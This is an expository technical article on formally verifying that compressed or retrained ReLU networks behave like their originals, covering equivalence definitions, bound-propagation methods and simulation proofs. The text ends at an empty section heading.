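# Equivalence checking between original and compressed or retrained neural networks

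## Compressed networks and what it means to verify one

Equivalence checking for neural networks is the attempt to prove that two trained networks behave alike on every input in a stated region. Compression is the usual reason for wanting such a proof. Engineers train a large network and test it until they trust it, but the phone or flight computer that has to run it lacks the memory or the power. So they derive a network that needs less memory or power and ship that instead. The trusted network is the original network, $f$, and its substitute is the replacement network, $f'$. The device therefore runs $f'$, although all the testing was done on $f$. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that a network pruned and retrained after validation should come with a proof that it still behaves like the reference.

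### The network as a formula

Most of the work on this problem concerns feedforward ReLU networks. Such a network is a stack of layers, and values pass through it in one direction, from input to output. Layer $k$ has a matrix of weights $W_k$ and a vector of constants $b_k$, the biases. In the notation of Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, with $\hat{x}_0$ for the input, a network of $L$ layers computes

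$$x_k = W_k\,\hat{x}_{k-1} + b_k \quad (k = 1, \dots, L), \qquad \hat{x}_k = \max(0, x_k) \quad (k < L),$$

and its output is $x_L$. The operation $\max(0, \cdot)$, which acts on each entry separately, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each entry of a layer between input and output is a hidden unit, or neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds its bias, and outputs the result if that is positive and zero otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early tool for proving properties of single networks, call the unit active in the first case and inactive in the second.

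Nearly all the difficulty of comparing two networks comes from the $\max$ in the ReLU. Without it, each network would reduce to a single linear map, and we could compare the two by subtracting one matrix from the other.

The networks that people verify tend to be small. Katz and colleagues worked on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 ReLU units, takes in the speed and course of two aircraft, and outputs advice on whether to turn. These networks have since become a standard test case for comparing two networks.

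### How a replacement comes about

For a proof, it matters a great deal whether $f'$ has the same layers and layer widths as $f$, and whether each hidden unit of $f$ has an identifiable counterpart in $f'$. A neuron pairing provides these counterparts.

Edge pruning, or unstructured pruning, sets individual weights to zero, often the smallest ones. The matrices keep their shapes, so the layer structure and the pairing of units stay the same. The seventh unit of layer 3 still corresponds to the seventh unit of layer 3 in the original network, with fewer inputs. However, scattered zeros bring little speedup unless the pruning is extreme and the software or hardware can exploit them, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains.

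Structured pruning therefore removes whole units (in image networks, whole filters or channels). Deleting unit $j$ of layer $k$ deletes row $j$ of $W_k$ and entry $j$ of $b_k$. It also deletes column $j$ of $W_{k+1}$, because the next layer no longer receives that value; *SPRUNN* (2026) describes the same effect for filters. The number of layers stays the same, but the widths shrink. If there is a record of which units were removed, it is still obvious which original unit each surviving unit corresponds to, and a verifier can fill the gaps. *NeuroDiff* (2020), a tool that assumes identical layer shapes, represents a removed neuron as one whose incoming weights are all zero. In a network with biases, the neuron's bias must also be zero, because a positive bias would make it output a constant. Li and colleagues insert a dummy unit with the fixed value 0 at the vacant position. Some structured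 pruning also removes entire layers, a variant that *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) includes in its definition, and the layers of the two networks then no longer correspond one to one.

Quantization stores the weights, and often the values passing between layers, at low precision, for instance as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) illustrate this by rounding the weights of a toy network to whole numbers. The input to one hidden unit's ReLU changes from $1.9x_1 - 2.1x_2$ to $2x_1 - 2x_2$, and the input to its neighbour's changes from $1.1x_1 + 1.0x_2$ to $x_1 + x_2$. Each unit still corresponds to one in the original network. According to Li and colleagues, most current quantization methods also leave the architecture unchanged.

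Retraining can mean fine-tuning or training from scratch. Engineers typically fine-tune a pruned network to recover lost accuracy. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and keeps the layer structure, so units can still be paired by position, though nothing in ordinary training forces paired units to stay close. Training from scratch on the same architecture also produces layers that match in number and width, but units in the same position may do unrelated jobs, so pairing them may mean very little. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* that training can arrive at vastly different solutions from run to run on the same data. They found that, on graphics processors, the weights of two runs diverged within 100 steps even with identical starting weights and data order.

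Distillation trains a new, usually smaller network (the student) to match the outputs of the original (the teacher). The designer chooses the student's depth and widths freely, so in general neither the layer structure nor any pairing of units carries over. *MI-to-Mid Distilled Compression (M2M-DC)* (2025) mentions recipes that also train the student to match some of the teacher's intermediate representations. This loosely ties certain layers together but does not match their units one to one.

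Engineers can chain these operations; *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the example of distilling and then quantizing. Later steps do not restore a pairing lost at an earlier one, so the quantized student can be paired with the unquantized student but not with the teacher.

Even where a pairing exists, its usefulness varies. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes a method that tries to reuse pieces of a proof about the original network on the compressed one. A relatively high share of the pieces worked for quantized networks, which suggests that most ReLU units kept their active or inactive states. The share was acceptable for pruned networks, but pruning could weaken the similarity between corresponding neurons and so increase the computation the search needs.

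### Why equal accuracy is not equal behaviour

The usual acceptance test for a compressed network compares its accuracy with the original's on a held-out test set. The trouble is that accuracy is an average, and opposite changes cancel in it. *HiFA4* (2026) writes this out for a quantized model. Let "helps" be the number of inputs that the original gets wrong and the replacement gets right, and "hurts" the number that go the other way. On $N$ test inputs the change in accuracy is

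$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \frac{\text{helps} - \text{hurts}}{N}.$$

A thousand of each gives zero.

The accuracies of two classifiers limit how often they can disagree. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of one classifier with 90% accuracy and another with 91%. They disagree on only 1% of inputs if the second corrects a few of the first one's errors and changes nothing else, but on 19% if their errors do not overlap. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two error rates, here 10% + 9% = 19%, because at least one classifier is wrong whenever the two disagree.

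Real compressed networks fall well inside that gap. In the preprint *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted the image classifier ResNet 50 to 8-bit integers using one converter's documented recipe, then compared the decisions of the original and converted networks on 7,854 images. Accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points, but the decision changed on 4.07% of the images, or about 320. The conversion repaired 102 errors and introduced 114, so roughly a hundred more images must have moved from one wrong class to another. These changes are partly due to chance, because the recipe sets its number ranges from a small sample of calibration images. Two builds from different samples disagreed on 3.44% of inputs.

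*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found larger effects in language models. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmark tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the baseline, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect. The switches in the two directions roughly balanced, which is a little puzzling because there are more ways for a correct answer to become wrong than for a wrong one to become correct. The paper's explanation is based on the margin, the gap between a network's highest and second-highest score. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so rounding noise changes them more often. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at 4 bits, 13.2% of the incorrect answers on one benchmark changed, compared with 5.0% of the correct ones.

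Pruning shows the same pattern, but separately trained networks also disagree without any compression. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report that separately trained copies of one image classifier, all at about 76% accuracy on the ImageNet dataset, disagree on about 15% of inputs. Disagreement between one pruned and one unpruned network is therefore weak evidence about pruning if the two came from different training runs. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and took the most common label for each image, which should remove much of the variation between runs. With half the weights removed, mean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 75.87%, and the most common label changed on 2,193 images. With 90% removed, mean accuracy was 72.60% and the most common label changed on 5,136 images, about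 a tenth of the test set.

These disagreements may mostly be close calls. In Rane's typical example, the original network labels a dog a golden retriever with probability 0.14, against 0.12 for cocker spaniel, and the converted network picks the spaniel. When Hooker and colleagues asked people to inspect the affected images, a fifth had a wrong or inadequate label to begin with, compared with 9% of the others. Such disagreements are probably acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but they are more worrying in a collision-avoidance system, where a close choice between two pieces of advice may well come at the moment when the advice matters.

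A test set is also only a sample. Rane made 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision, and none of them changed any decisions on the 7,854 test images. That result supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.04% of decisions differ on inputs of the same kind as the test images. The claim does not extend to inputs chosen by an adversary. Paulsen and colleagues observe that testing can find such inputs but cannot show that none exist.

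### Proving a bound over a whole region

A typical property to prove is that $|f(x) - f'(x)| \le \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in an input region $X$, where $\varepsilon$ is a chosen limit. The region might be all points with $x_1$ between 4 and 6 and $x_2$ between 1 and 5. Because $X$ contains infinitely many points, a verifier computes with sets of values instead of testing each point. At each stage it calculates a range that contains every value the network can produce there, and perhaps some values that it cannot. This is called sound over-approximation. If the range for the difference lies inside $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, the property holds. If the range extends beyond those limits, the check is inconclusive, because the values outside them may be ones that no input produces.

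A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness is essential. ReluDiff, for instance, rounds the ends of its ranges outward so that floating-point error cannot invalidate a proof. Completeness is less essential. Paulsen and colleagues compare their tool with DeepPoly, which produces valid proofs but fails on some true properties however long it runs. In practice, even a complete method can run out of time, so a run ends as verified, falsified or unknown.

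The simplest sound method is interval analysis, and Paulsen and colleagues have a one-line example of how it goes wrong. Take $f(x) = 2.1x$ and $f'(x) = 2x$ on the region $[-1, 1]$. The range of $f$ is $[-2.1, 2.1]$ and the range of $f'$ is $[-2, 2]$. To subtract one interval from another soundly, one takes the lowest value of the first minus the highest of the second, and the highest of the first minus the lowest of the second:

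$$[-2.1, 2.1] - [-2, 2] = [-4.1, 4.1].$$

The true difference is $0.1x$, which ranges over $[-0.1, 0.1]$. The computed bound is correct but 41 times too wide, because it allows for $f$ receiving the input 1 while $f'$ receives $-1$, even though both networks always get the same $x$.

Symbolic bounds avoid this problem by keeping $x$ as a symbol for as long as possible. The verifier carries the expressions $2.1x$ and $2x$ forward, subtracts them to get $0.1x$, and only then substitutes the limits of $x$. This gives the exact range, $[-0.1, 0.1]$.

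Suppose a ReLU is applied to each function, so the comparison is between $\max(0, 2.1x)$ and $\max(0, 2x)$. On $[-1, 1]$, the input to each ReLU can be positive or negative, so both neurons are unstable and neither output is a single linear expression in $x$. Basic symbolic analysis then replaces the symbolic expressions with the ranges $[0, 2.1]$ and $[0, 2]$, whose difference is $[-2, 2.1]$. The true range of the difference is $[0, 0.1]$. With a required limit of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the property would be true, but the analysis would fail to prove it.

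Splitting the input region at 0 restores the lost precision. On $[-1, 0]$ both units are inactive, so both outputs and their difference are 0. On $[0, 1]$ both are active, so their outputs remain symbolic expressions in $x$, and the difference is $0.1x$, which lies between 0 and 0.1. The union of the two ranges is $[0, 0.1]$, which is exact, and verification now succeeds for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If the limit had been 0.05, testing $x = 1$ would have produced a counterexample.

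With several inputs, the verifier has to choose which one to split, and a bad choice does not tighten the output bounds. Paulsen and colleagues give the example $\text{ReLU}(5x_1) + \text{ReLU}(2x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, with $x_1$ in $[1, 3]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1]$. The first pass bounds the output to $[4, 17]$. Halving the range of $x_1$ gives $[4, 17]$ again, because $x_1$ feeds only a neuron that is always active. Halving the range of $x_2$, which feeds both unstable neurons, gives $[5, 16]$.

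Splitting can make the bounds on a ReLU network as tight as one likes, but the number of splits needed can be very large. Each unstable neuron has two possible states, so 300 of them allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or around $10^{90}$. Comparing two networks involves the neurons of both. Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of a single ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. They also found that many neurons could be ignored in practice, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more.

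### Outputs or internal states

The example above compares only the outputs of the two functions. One way to justify a replacement is to bound the difference between these outputs over the whole region, so that the hidden layers matter only through their effect on that difference. The other is to find a simulation relation, which is a relation between the hidden values of $f$ and those of $f'$ that every step preserves and that implies the required relation between the outputs. Such a proof also shows how the two computations stay related at each step, but it requires specifying which internal values of $f'$ correspond to which internal values of $f$. Edge pruning and quantization leave an obvious candidate for this correspondence, while distillation and training from scratch do not. This raises the question of whether a proof about outputs alone can replace a simulation proof when the hidden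 layers of the two networks have no known correspondence.

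## What counts as equivalent behaviour

A proof that compares only outputs still needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same. The strictest rule is exact equality. The networks $f$ and $f'$ are exactly equivalent on an input region $X$ if

$$\forall x \in X: \quad f(x) = f'(x).$$

Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) call this strict equivalence in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, and note that it is a mathematical equivalence relation. Every network is equivalent to itself, the order of the two networks does not matter, and if $f$ is equivalent to $f'$ and $f'$ is equivalent to $f''$, then $f$ is equivalent to $f''$.

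Compressed networks almost never compute exactly the same function as the original. Rounding $2.1x$ to $2x$, for example, gives a function that matches the original only at $x = 0$. *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions* (Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz, 2020) describes two ways to get a usable definition, either by loosening the equality or by shrinking the region of inputs. In practice people usually do some of both.

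### A tolerance on the outputs

The most direct way to loosen equality is to allow a fixed error. The networks are ε-equivalent on $X$ if

$$\forall x \in X: \quad \|f(x) - f'(x)\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The same $\varepsilon$ applies to every input in the region. The bars stand for a norm, which turns a list of differences into a single number, and the choice of norm changes what $\varepsilon$ means. Suppose two networks have ten outputs each, and each output differs by 0.01 between them. The Chebyshev norm takes the largest difference and gives 0.01, while the Manhattan norm adds the differences and gives 0.1. Some definitions use $<$ instead of $\le$, which matters only if a difference equals $\varepsilon$ exactly.

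Choosing $\varepsilon$ takes judgement. Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest looking at counterexamples for each candidate value and asking whether a user would regard the two outputs as the same. This is manageable when the output is a quantity someone will use directly, such as a steering angle. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore consider ε-equivalence particularly suitable for regression, where networks predict numbers. It fits classifiers less well, because their users mostly care which class scores highest.

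### Agreement on the class

Top-1 equivalence compares only the winning class:

$$\forall x \in X: \quad \arg\max_i f_i(x) = \arg\max_i f'_i(x).$$

Kleine Büning and colleagues introduced it under the name one-hot equivalence.

Neither ε-equivalence nor agreement on the top class implies the other. Let $f$ output $(0.51, 0.49)$ on some input and $f'$ output $(0.49, 0.51)$. Each score differs by 0.02, so the two networks are 0.02-equivalent there in the Chebyshev norm, yet they choose different classes. Now let $f'$ instead multiply every score of $f$ by 100. The two networks then agree on the class for every input, but their scores can be arbitrarily far apart. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber and colleagues report benchmark queries on which checking the two properties gave different verdicts. Switching from one property to the other does not make the problem easier in principle,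 since both are coNP-complete for ReLU networks, roughly as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

Comparing the networks' highest-scoring classes requires a rule for ties. Kleine Büning and colleagues require the original to have a unique highest score. Eleftheriadis and colleagues break ties in favour of the class with the lower number. Under the formal definition in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, every class with the highest score in $f$ must also have the highest score in $f'$, but other classes may tie with it. $f'$ can therefore produce a tie where $f$ has a single highest-scoring class, and the software that reads the output might then pick a different class from the one $f$ scored highest.

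Top-$k$ equivalence is less strict. Kleine Büning and colleagues require only that, for every $x$ in $X$, the original's top class be among the $k$ highest-scoring classes of the replacement. They reason that a replacement that errs within these limits at least makes sensible errors. The definition is asymmetric. Suppose $f$ ranks three classes A, B, C and $f'$ ranks them C, A, B. With $k = 2$, the replacement $f'$ passes because it ranks A second. If the networks swap roles, the check fails because $f$ ranks C third.

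The similarly named top-$k$ argsort equivalence of Eleftheriadis and colleagues instead requires the first $k$ places of the two rankings to match in order. The outputs $(0.3, 0.5, 0.2)$ and $(0.25, 0.6, 0.15)$ meet this requirement for every $k$, since both rank the second class first, the first class second and the third class last. For $k = 1$, both definitions reduce to Top-1 equivalence. As $k$ grows, the definition of Kleine Büning and colleagues gets weaker while the argsort definition gets stronger, so "top-3 equivalence" is ambiguous unless the definition is specified.

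### When a bound on the scores settles the class

An output bound does guarantee the class wherever the original has a large enough margin. Suppose no score differs by more than $\varepsilon$ between the two networks at input $x$. Let $k$ be the top class of $f$, and suppose its margin there is greater than $2\varepsilon$. In the worst case the replacement lowers the score of $k$ by $\varepsilon$ and raises the score of a rival $j$ by $\varepsilon$, so

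$$f'_k(x) - f'_j(x) \;\ge\; \bigl(f_k(x) - \varepsilon\bigr) - \bigl(f_j(x) + \varepsilon\bigr) \;=\; f_k(x) - f_j(x) - 2\varepsilon \;>\; 0.$$

This holds for every other class $j$, so $k$ is still the top class. The factor of 2 is necessary because, if the original scores are $(2\varepsilon, 0)$, the replacement may output $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, a tie. In the example with 0.51 and 0.49, the margin was 0.02 and $2\varepsilon$ was 0.04, so the bound did not guarantee the same top class. With the Manhattan norm, a margin above $\varepsilon$ is enough, because the changes to the two scores add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

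The argument also works with the networks exchanged, because the bound is symmetric. If $f'$ has a margin above $2\varepsilon$ at some input in $X$, then $f$ chooses the same class there. This version is more useful on a device that runs only $f'$, because the device can compare the margin of $f'$ with $2\varepsilon$ and pass doubtful cases to a fallback without evaluating $f$.

### Agreement only where the original is confident

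Teuber and colleagues build the idea of a margin into the property itself. Most classifiers turn their raw scores, called logits, into confidences that add up to 1, using the softmax function

$$\text{softmax}_i(z) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Take an input region $Y$ and a threshold $\delta$ with $\tfrac12 \le \delta < 1$. The replacement is δ-Top-1 equivalent to the original on $Y$ if the two are Top-1 equivalent on the smaller region

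$$\{x \in Y \mid \exists i: \text{softmax}_i(f(x)) \ge \delta\}.$$

The replacement must choose the same class as the original wherever the original's confidence is at least $\delta$, but its own confidence may differ. Any output is allowed on the remaining inputs.

Verifiers work on the logits, since exponentials are awkward for them, so the threshold has to become a condition on logits. Suppose class $i$ has confidence at least $\delta$. All the other classes share what is left, so each rival $j$ has confidence at most $1 - \delta$. When one confidence is divided by the other, the softmax denominators cancel:

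$$\frac{\text{softmax}_i(z)}{\text{softmax}_j(z)} = e^{z_i - z_j} \ge \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z_i - z_j \ge \ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.9$, the gap is $\ln 9$, about 2.197. By the margin argument, if each logit differs between the two networks by less than half of that, about 1.098, they must predict the same class wherever the original is at least 90% confident. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds, with the halved values rounded down.

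| Confidence $\delta$ | Implied logit gap | Keep the output bound below | Lowest confidence compatible with the gap (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.099 | 0.549 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 1.098 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 2.297 | 0.917 |
| 0.999 | 6.907 | 3.453 | 0.991 |

The last column shows how much looser the gap condition is than the confidence condition. Every input with confidence of at least $\delta$ satisfies the gap condition, but with more than two classes, some less confident inputs satisfy it too. If nine other classes each score 2.197 below the top class, the top class's confidence is only 0.5. A verifier that uses the gap condition therefore has to prove agreement on some inputs that the definition excludes. The method is still sound, but it can fail to prove a true property because of one of these inputs. The two conditions are equivalent for two classes, and for any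 fixed number of classes the difference between them shrinks to zero as $\delta$ approaches 1.

One objection to using a confidence threshold is that a network's confidence may be badly calibrated, so that answers given with 90% confidence are not right about 90% of the time. Scaling the logits changes softmax confidence without affecting accuracy. In a two-class network, for example, doubling every logit raises a confidence of 0.75 to 0.9 but changes no decision. Two original networks that make identical decisions can therefore exceed the threshold on very different sets of inputs.

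Teuber and colleagues reply that equivalence checking treats the original as the trusted reference, including its confidence. They also point to research on training calibrated networks as a remedy. This seems a sound defence of the definition, because the aim is to match $f$, and a replacement that copies a confident mistake does match it. It is a weaker defence of the result's usefulness. Engineers normally come to trust a classifier by testing its decisions, which gives no evidence about its confidences. If the original is underconfident, few inputs reach the threshold and the proof covers very little (if none reach it, the property holds vacuously). If the original is overconfident, the proof covers many inputs, including some that the original misclassifies. A report of δ-Top-1 equivalence ought to include the share of realistic inputs that reach the threshold.

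### Replacing a replacement

Because engineers often compress in several steps, it matters whether the guarantees can be chained. A fixed tolerance cannot. Let three networks output the constants 0, 0.04 and 0.08, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Each is ε-equivalent to the next, but the first and third differ by 0.08. In mathematical terms, ε-equivalence is not transitive. What survives is the triangle inequality. If the first step has a bound of $\varepsilon_1$ on region $X_1$ and the second a bound of $\varepsilon_2$ on region $X_2$, then

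$$\|f(x) - f''(x)\| \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \qquad \text{for all } x \in X_1 \cap X_2.$$

The errors add up, and the guarantee holds only where the regions overlap.

Suppose engineers prune a classifier, fine-tune it and then quantize it, and prove a bound of 0.5 on the change in the logits at each step. Each bound is well under 1.098, so each step alone preserves every decision made with 90% confidence. The bounds add up to 1.5, which guarantees a decision only if its logit gap is above 3, or its confidence above about 95.3%. A decision that the original made with 92% confidence is therefore not guaranteed to survive all three steps, even though each step alone would preserve it. The sum is a worst case because errors from different steps may partly cancel. Comparing the first network directly with the last could give a smaller bound, but those two networks are less alike than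 the pairs compared at each step.

Top-1 equivalence avoids the accumulation. If $f$ and $f'$ always choose the same class, and so do $f'$ and $f''$, then so do $f$ and $f''$ wherever both proofs apply. Kleine Büning and colleagues note that top-$k$ equivalence for $k > 1$ is not transitive. For example, with $k = 2$, three successive networks might rank the classes (A, B, C), (B, A, C) and (B, C, A). Each network's top class is in the next network's top two, but the third network ranks the first network's top class last.

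δ-Top-1 equivalence breaks in a less obvious way. Take $\delta = 0.9$ and an input that $f$ assigns to class A with confidence 0.95. The first replacement also chooses A, but with confidence 0.6, which the definition allows. When $f'$ then serves as the reference for $f''$, this input is below the threshold, so $f''$ may choose B. Both proofs are valid and the final network still contradicts a confident decision of the original. To rule this out, engineers have to check each new network against $f$ itself, or carry along a bound on the logits.

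### Which inputs to cover

All of these definitions depend on the input region, and requiring equivalence over the whole input space is usually too strict. Kleine Büning and colleagues compared small classifiers of 8-by-8-pixel handwritten digits with pruned and distilled versions. When they placed no restriction on the input, their solver found a counterexample to equivalence within a minute in every case. They print one, an image that the original network classifies as a 5 and a half-pruned network classifies as a 6. They regard it as negligible in practice and not a valid input. Training encourages networks to agree near the training data but does not constrain them to agree elsewhere.

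The method therefore restricts the region to inputs near real data. A clustering algorithm divides the training images into groups until each group contains images of only one digit, and each region is a ball around the centre of a group. The radius is the average distance of the images from the centre rather than the largest, because an image at the edge may lie on a genuine border between two digits. One can also search for the smallest radius at which a counterexample appears.

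Balls around data points can fail to cover new inputs. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) shows this for robustness, the property that a single network keeps its answer when the input changes slightly. In an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network misreads a training image of a 1 as an 8 after an adversarial change of at most 0.2 to any pixel. A verified ball around that image must therefore have a radius smaller than 0.2. Typical test images lie much further from their nearest training image, and in the paper's comparison the neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. Geng, Le and colleagues call such a specification overfitted.

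Their alternative describes a region by what happens inside the network. An activation pattern lists some hidden units that must be active and some that must be inactive, and the region consists of all inputs that produce the pattern. To find a pattern for a digit, they count how often each unit is active on training images of that digit and keep the units that behave consistently. How consistent they have to be is adjustable:

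- If a unit must be in the same state for every training image of a zero, 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set follow the resulting pattern, and so do 20 images of other digits.
- If 99% is enough, more units qualify and the pattern becomes stricter. Now 775 zeros follow it, with one intruder.
- At 90%, only 111 zeros are left, with no intruders.

Patterns of hidden-unit activity that a verifier could prove safe covered up to 84% of the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) criticizes the assumption that every consistent unit matters and looks for the smallest pattern that still suffices for a proof. A pattern with fewer conditions on the hidden units covers a larger region of inputs.

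This criticism applies only partly to comparing two networks. Robustness checks use balls partly because the correct label is known only at the data point and is hoped to hold for its neighbours. Equivalence checking needs no labels, since the original network gives an answer for every input, so in principle the region can be any size. The criticism of coverage still applies, because an operator learns very little about future inputs from checking a thousand tiny balls around test images. Activation patterns might help here too. A pattern in the hidden units of $f$ defines a region without any neuron pairing, and if $f$ provably gives one class throughout that region, Top-1 equivalence there only requires a proof that $f'$ gives the same class.

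The regions are small mostly because equivalence stops being true on larger ones. Teuber and colleagues observe that Top-1 equivalence is typically impossible to prove over large parts of the input space, because pruning invariably changes behaviour. The geometry makes this plausible. Suppose a connected region contains inputs that $f$ assigns to different classes. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously, so somewhere between those inputs the top two scores are equal. The two networks can agree throughout the region only if their decision boundaries coincide exactly inside it, and almost any change to the weights will shift a boundary a little. Allowing the scores to differ within a tolerance accommodates such changes better, but the tolerance needed grows with the region. For example, $2.1x$ and $2x$ differ by at most 0.1 on $[-1, 1]$ and by as much as 1 on $[-10, 10]$.

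There is a trade-off between the size of the region and the strength of the property. δ-Top-1 equivalence does not require agreement near the original's decision boundaries, so it can cover a much larger region. Teuber and colleagues test it on classifiers of particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, using boxes whose sides they measure in standard deviations of the input data, without reference to individual data points. For most purposes, the weaker property over a larger region seems more useful. Compression tends to flip decisions with small margins, as Dutta and colleagues found in language models, so the property mainly excludes inputs where agreement was least likely.

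### Updates that are meant to change something

Engineers also retrain networks to improve them, so some of the differences that have counted as damage so far can be desirable. Eleftheriadis and colleagues mention updates that make a network withstand adversarial inputs or that fill gaps in its coverage of the input domain. Kleine Büning and colleagues found a counterexample to equivalence in an image that the original network misclassifies as a 5 and a half-pruned network classifies, correctly in their view, as a 0. They suggest retraining the original on that image. If the retrained network were then proved Top-1 equivalent to the original over a region containing the image, the proof would show that the retraining had failed.

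The natural remedy is to require equivalence only on $X \setminus C$, where $C$ is the part of the region $X$ in which behaviour is meant to change. Inside $C$ the new network needs its own requirement, for instance that it always outputs a particular class, because otherwise it could do anything there. If $X$ and $C$ are both boxes, $X \setminus C$ is easy to describe to a verifier, because it can be split into at most $2n$ smaller boxes, where $n$ is the number of inputs.

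If the specification sets a tolerance on the scores, it needs a looser bound in a strip around $C$, because the difference between two ReLU networks is continuous. Suppose an output has to change by at least 1 inside $C$ and by at most 0.1 outside, and the difference between the networks can grow by at most 3 per unit of distance. Going from 0.1 to 1 then takes a distance of at least 0.3, so no retrained network can meet the specification unless the strip is at least that wide.

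Engineers still have to choose $C$ when they use a confidence threshold. δ-Top-1 equivalence lets the new network correct the original's low-confidence mistakes but not its high-confidence ones, which may be the mistakes that prompted the retraining. Engineers also have to fix $C$ before they see where the two networks disagree, because any retrained network will pass if they choose $C$ afterwards to fit the disagreements.

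## Simulation proofs and their neural-network versions

Software engineers had to justify replacing one data representation with another long before anyone compressed a neural network. A program may call for a set of numbers, while the computer can only store lists, arrays and bits. The programmer has to choose a representation, which someone may later replace with a faster one. *Proof of correctness of data representations* (Hoare, 1972) proposed a way to prove that such a choice leaves the program correct. Computer scientists use the term data refinement for changing how a program represents its data while keeping its observable behaviour correct.

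### A set stored as a sorted list

Suppose a program uses a set $s$ of whole numbers, which starts empty. The operation insert($n$) adds $n$ to the set, and member($n$) returns whether $n$ is in it. The implementation stores a list $l$, which also starts empty. To insert $n$, it scans the list for the first entry that is at least $n$. If that entry equals $n$, it changes nothing. Otherwise it places $n$ just before that entry, or at the end if every entry is smaller. To compute member($n$), it scans to the same place and returns yes only if $n$ is there.

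The proof needs a relation between sets and lists. Let $R(s, l)$ hold when the list $l$ contains exactly the members of the set $s$, in strictly increasing order. For example, $R$ relates $\{2, 5, 9\}$ to $(2, 5, 9)$ but not to $(5, 2, 9)$. The proof then requires three checks.

- At the start, the set and the list are both empty, so $R$ holds.
- If $R(s, l)$ holds before insert($n$), it holds afterwards. The new list contains the old entries and $n$, with no repeats, and $n$ stands after everything smaller and before everything larger. Inserting 7 in the example gives $\{2, 5, 7, 9\}$ and $(2, 5, 7, 9)$.
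- If $R(s, l)$ holds, member($n$) gives the same answer on both sides and changes neither. The walk stops at the first entry that is at least $n$, and since the list increases, $n$ cannot appear later.

The list and the set therefore give the same answers for any sequence of insertions and questions, so there is no need to check each sequence separately.

The last check would fail without requiring the list to be sorted. On the list $(5, 2, 9)$, a search for 2 stops at 5 and wrongly answers no. The relation therefore has to include facts about the internal state that users of the program never see. *Data Refinement Refined* (He, Hoare and Sanders, 1986) describes Hoare's original method as having two separate parts, an invariant (here, that the list stays sorted) and a function that maps each concrete value to the abstract value it stands for. The paper combines them into a single relation,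 called a simulation.

### Three conditions and an induction

Call the trusted system abstract and its implementation concrete. If both are deterministic, a simulation relation $R$ between abstract states $a$ and concrete states $c$ has to meet three conditions:

1. **Start:** $R$ holds between the two initial states.
2. **Step:** if $R(a, c)$ holds and both systems perform the same operation, $R$ holds between the two resulting states.
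3. **Output:** if $R(a, c)$ holds, the outputs read from $a$ and $c$ stand in the required relation, such as equality.

Soundness follows by induction on the number of steps. $R$ holds after zero steps by the start condition. If $R$ holds after $n$ steps, it holds after $n + 1$ by the step condition. So $R$ holds whenever the run ends, and the output condition then implies the result.

Nondeterminism complicates the step condition. When a specification leaves choices open, an implementation is correct if it produces only outputs that the specification allows. In a forward simulation, whenever $R(a, c)$ holds and the concrete system can move from $c$ to $c'$, the abstract system must be able to move from $a$ to some $a'$ with $R(a', c')$. A backward simulation starts from the later states. Whenever the concrete system can move from $c$ to $c'$ and $R(a', c')$ holds, there must be an abstract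 state $a$ with $R(a, c)$ from which the abstract system can move to $a'$. The start and output conditions change to match. Lynch and Vaandrager use these names in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, while He and colleagues call the two kinds downwards and upwards simulation.

An example in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) shows why one direction of simulation is not always enough. Two systems each display ten arbitrary values, one after another. The specification picks all ten before displaying any, and the implementation picks each value as it displays it. A user cannot tell the two systems apart. A forward simulation fails because the specification must choose its tenth value before the implementation has chosen one, and the two values may differ. A backward simulation works because it relates a partly finished run of the implementation to every list of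 ten values that begins with those already displayed, and the end of the run determines which list is right.

### Does simulation demand more than correct outputs?

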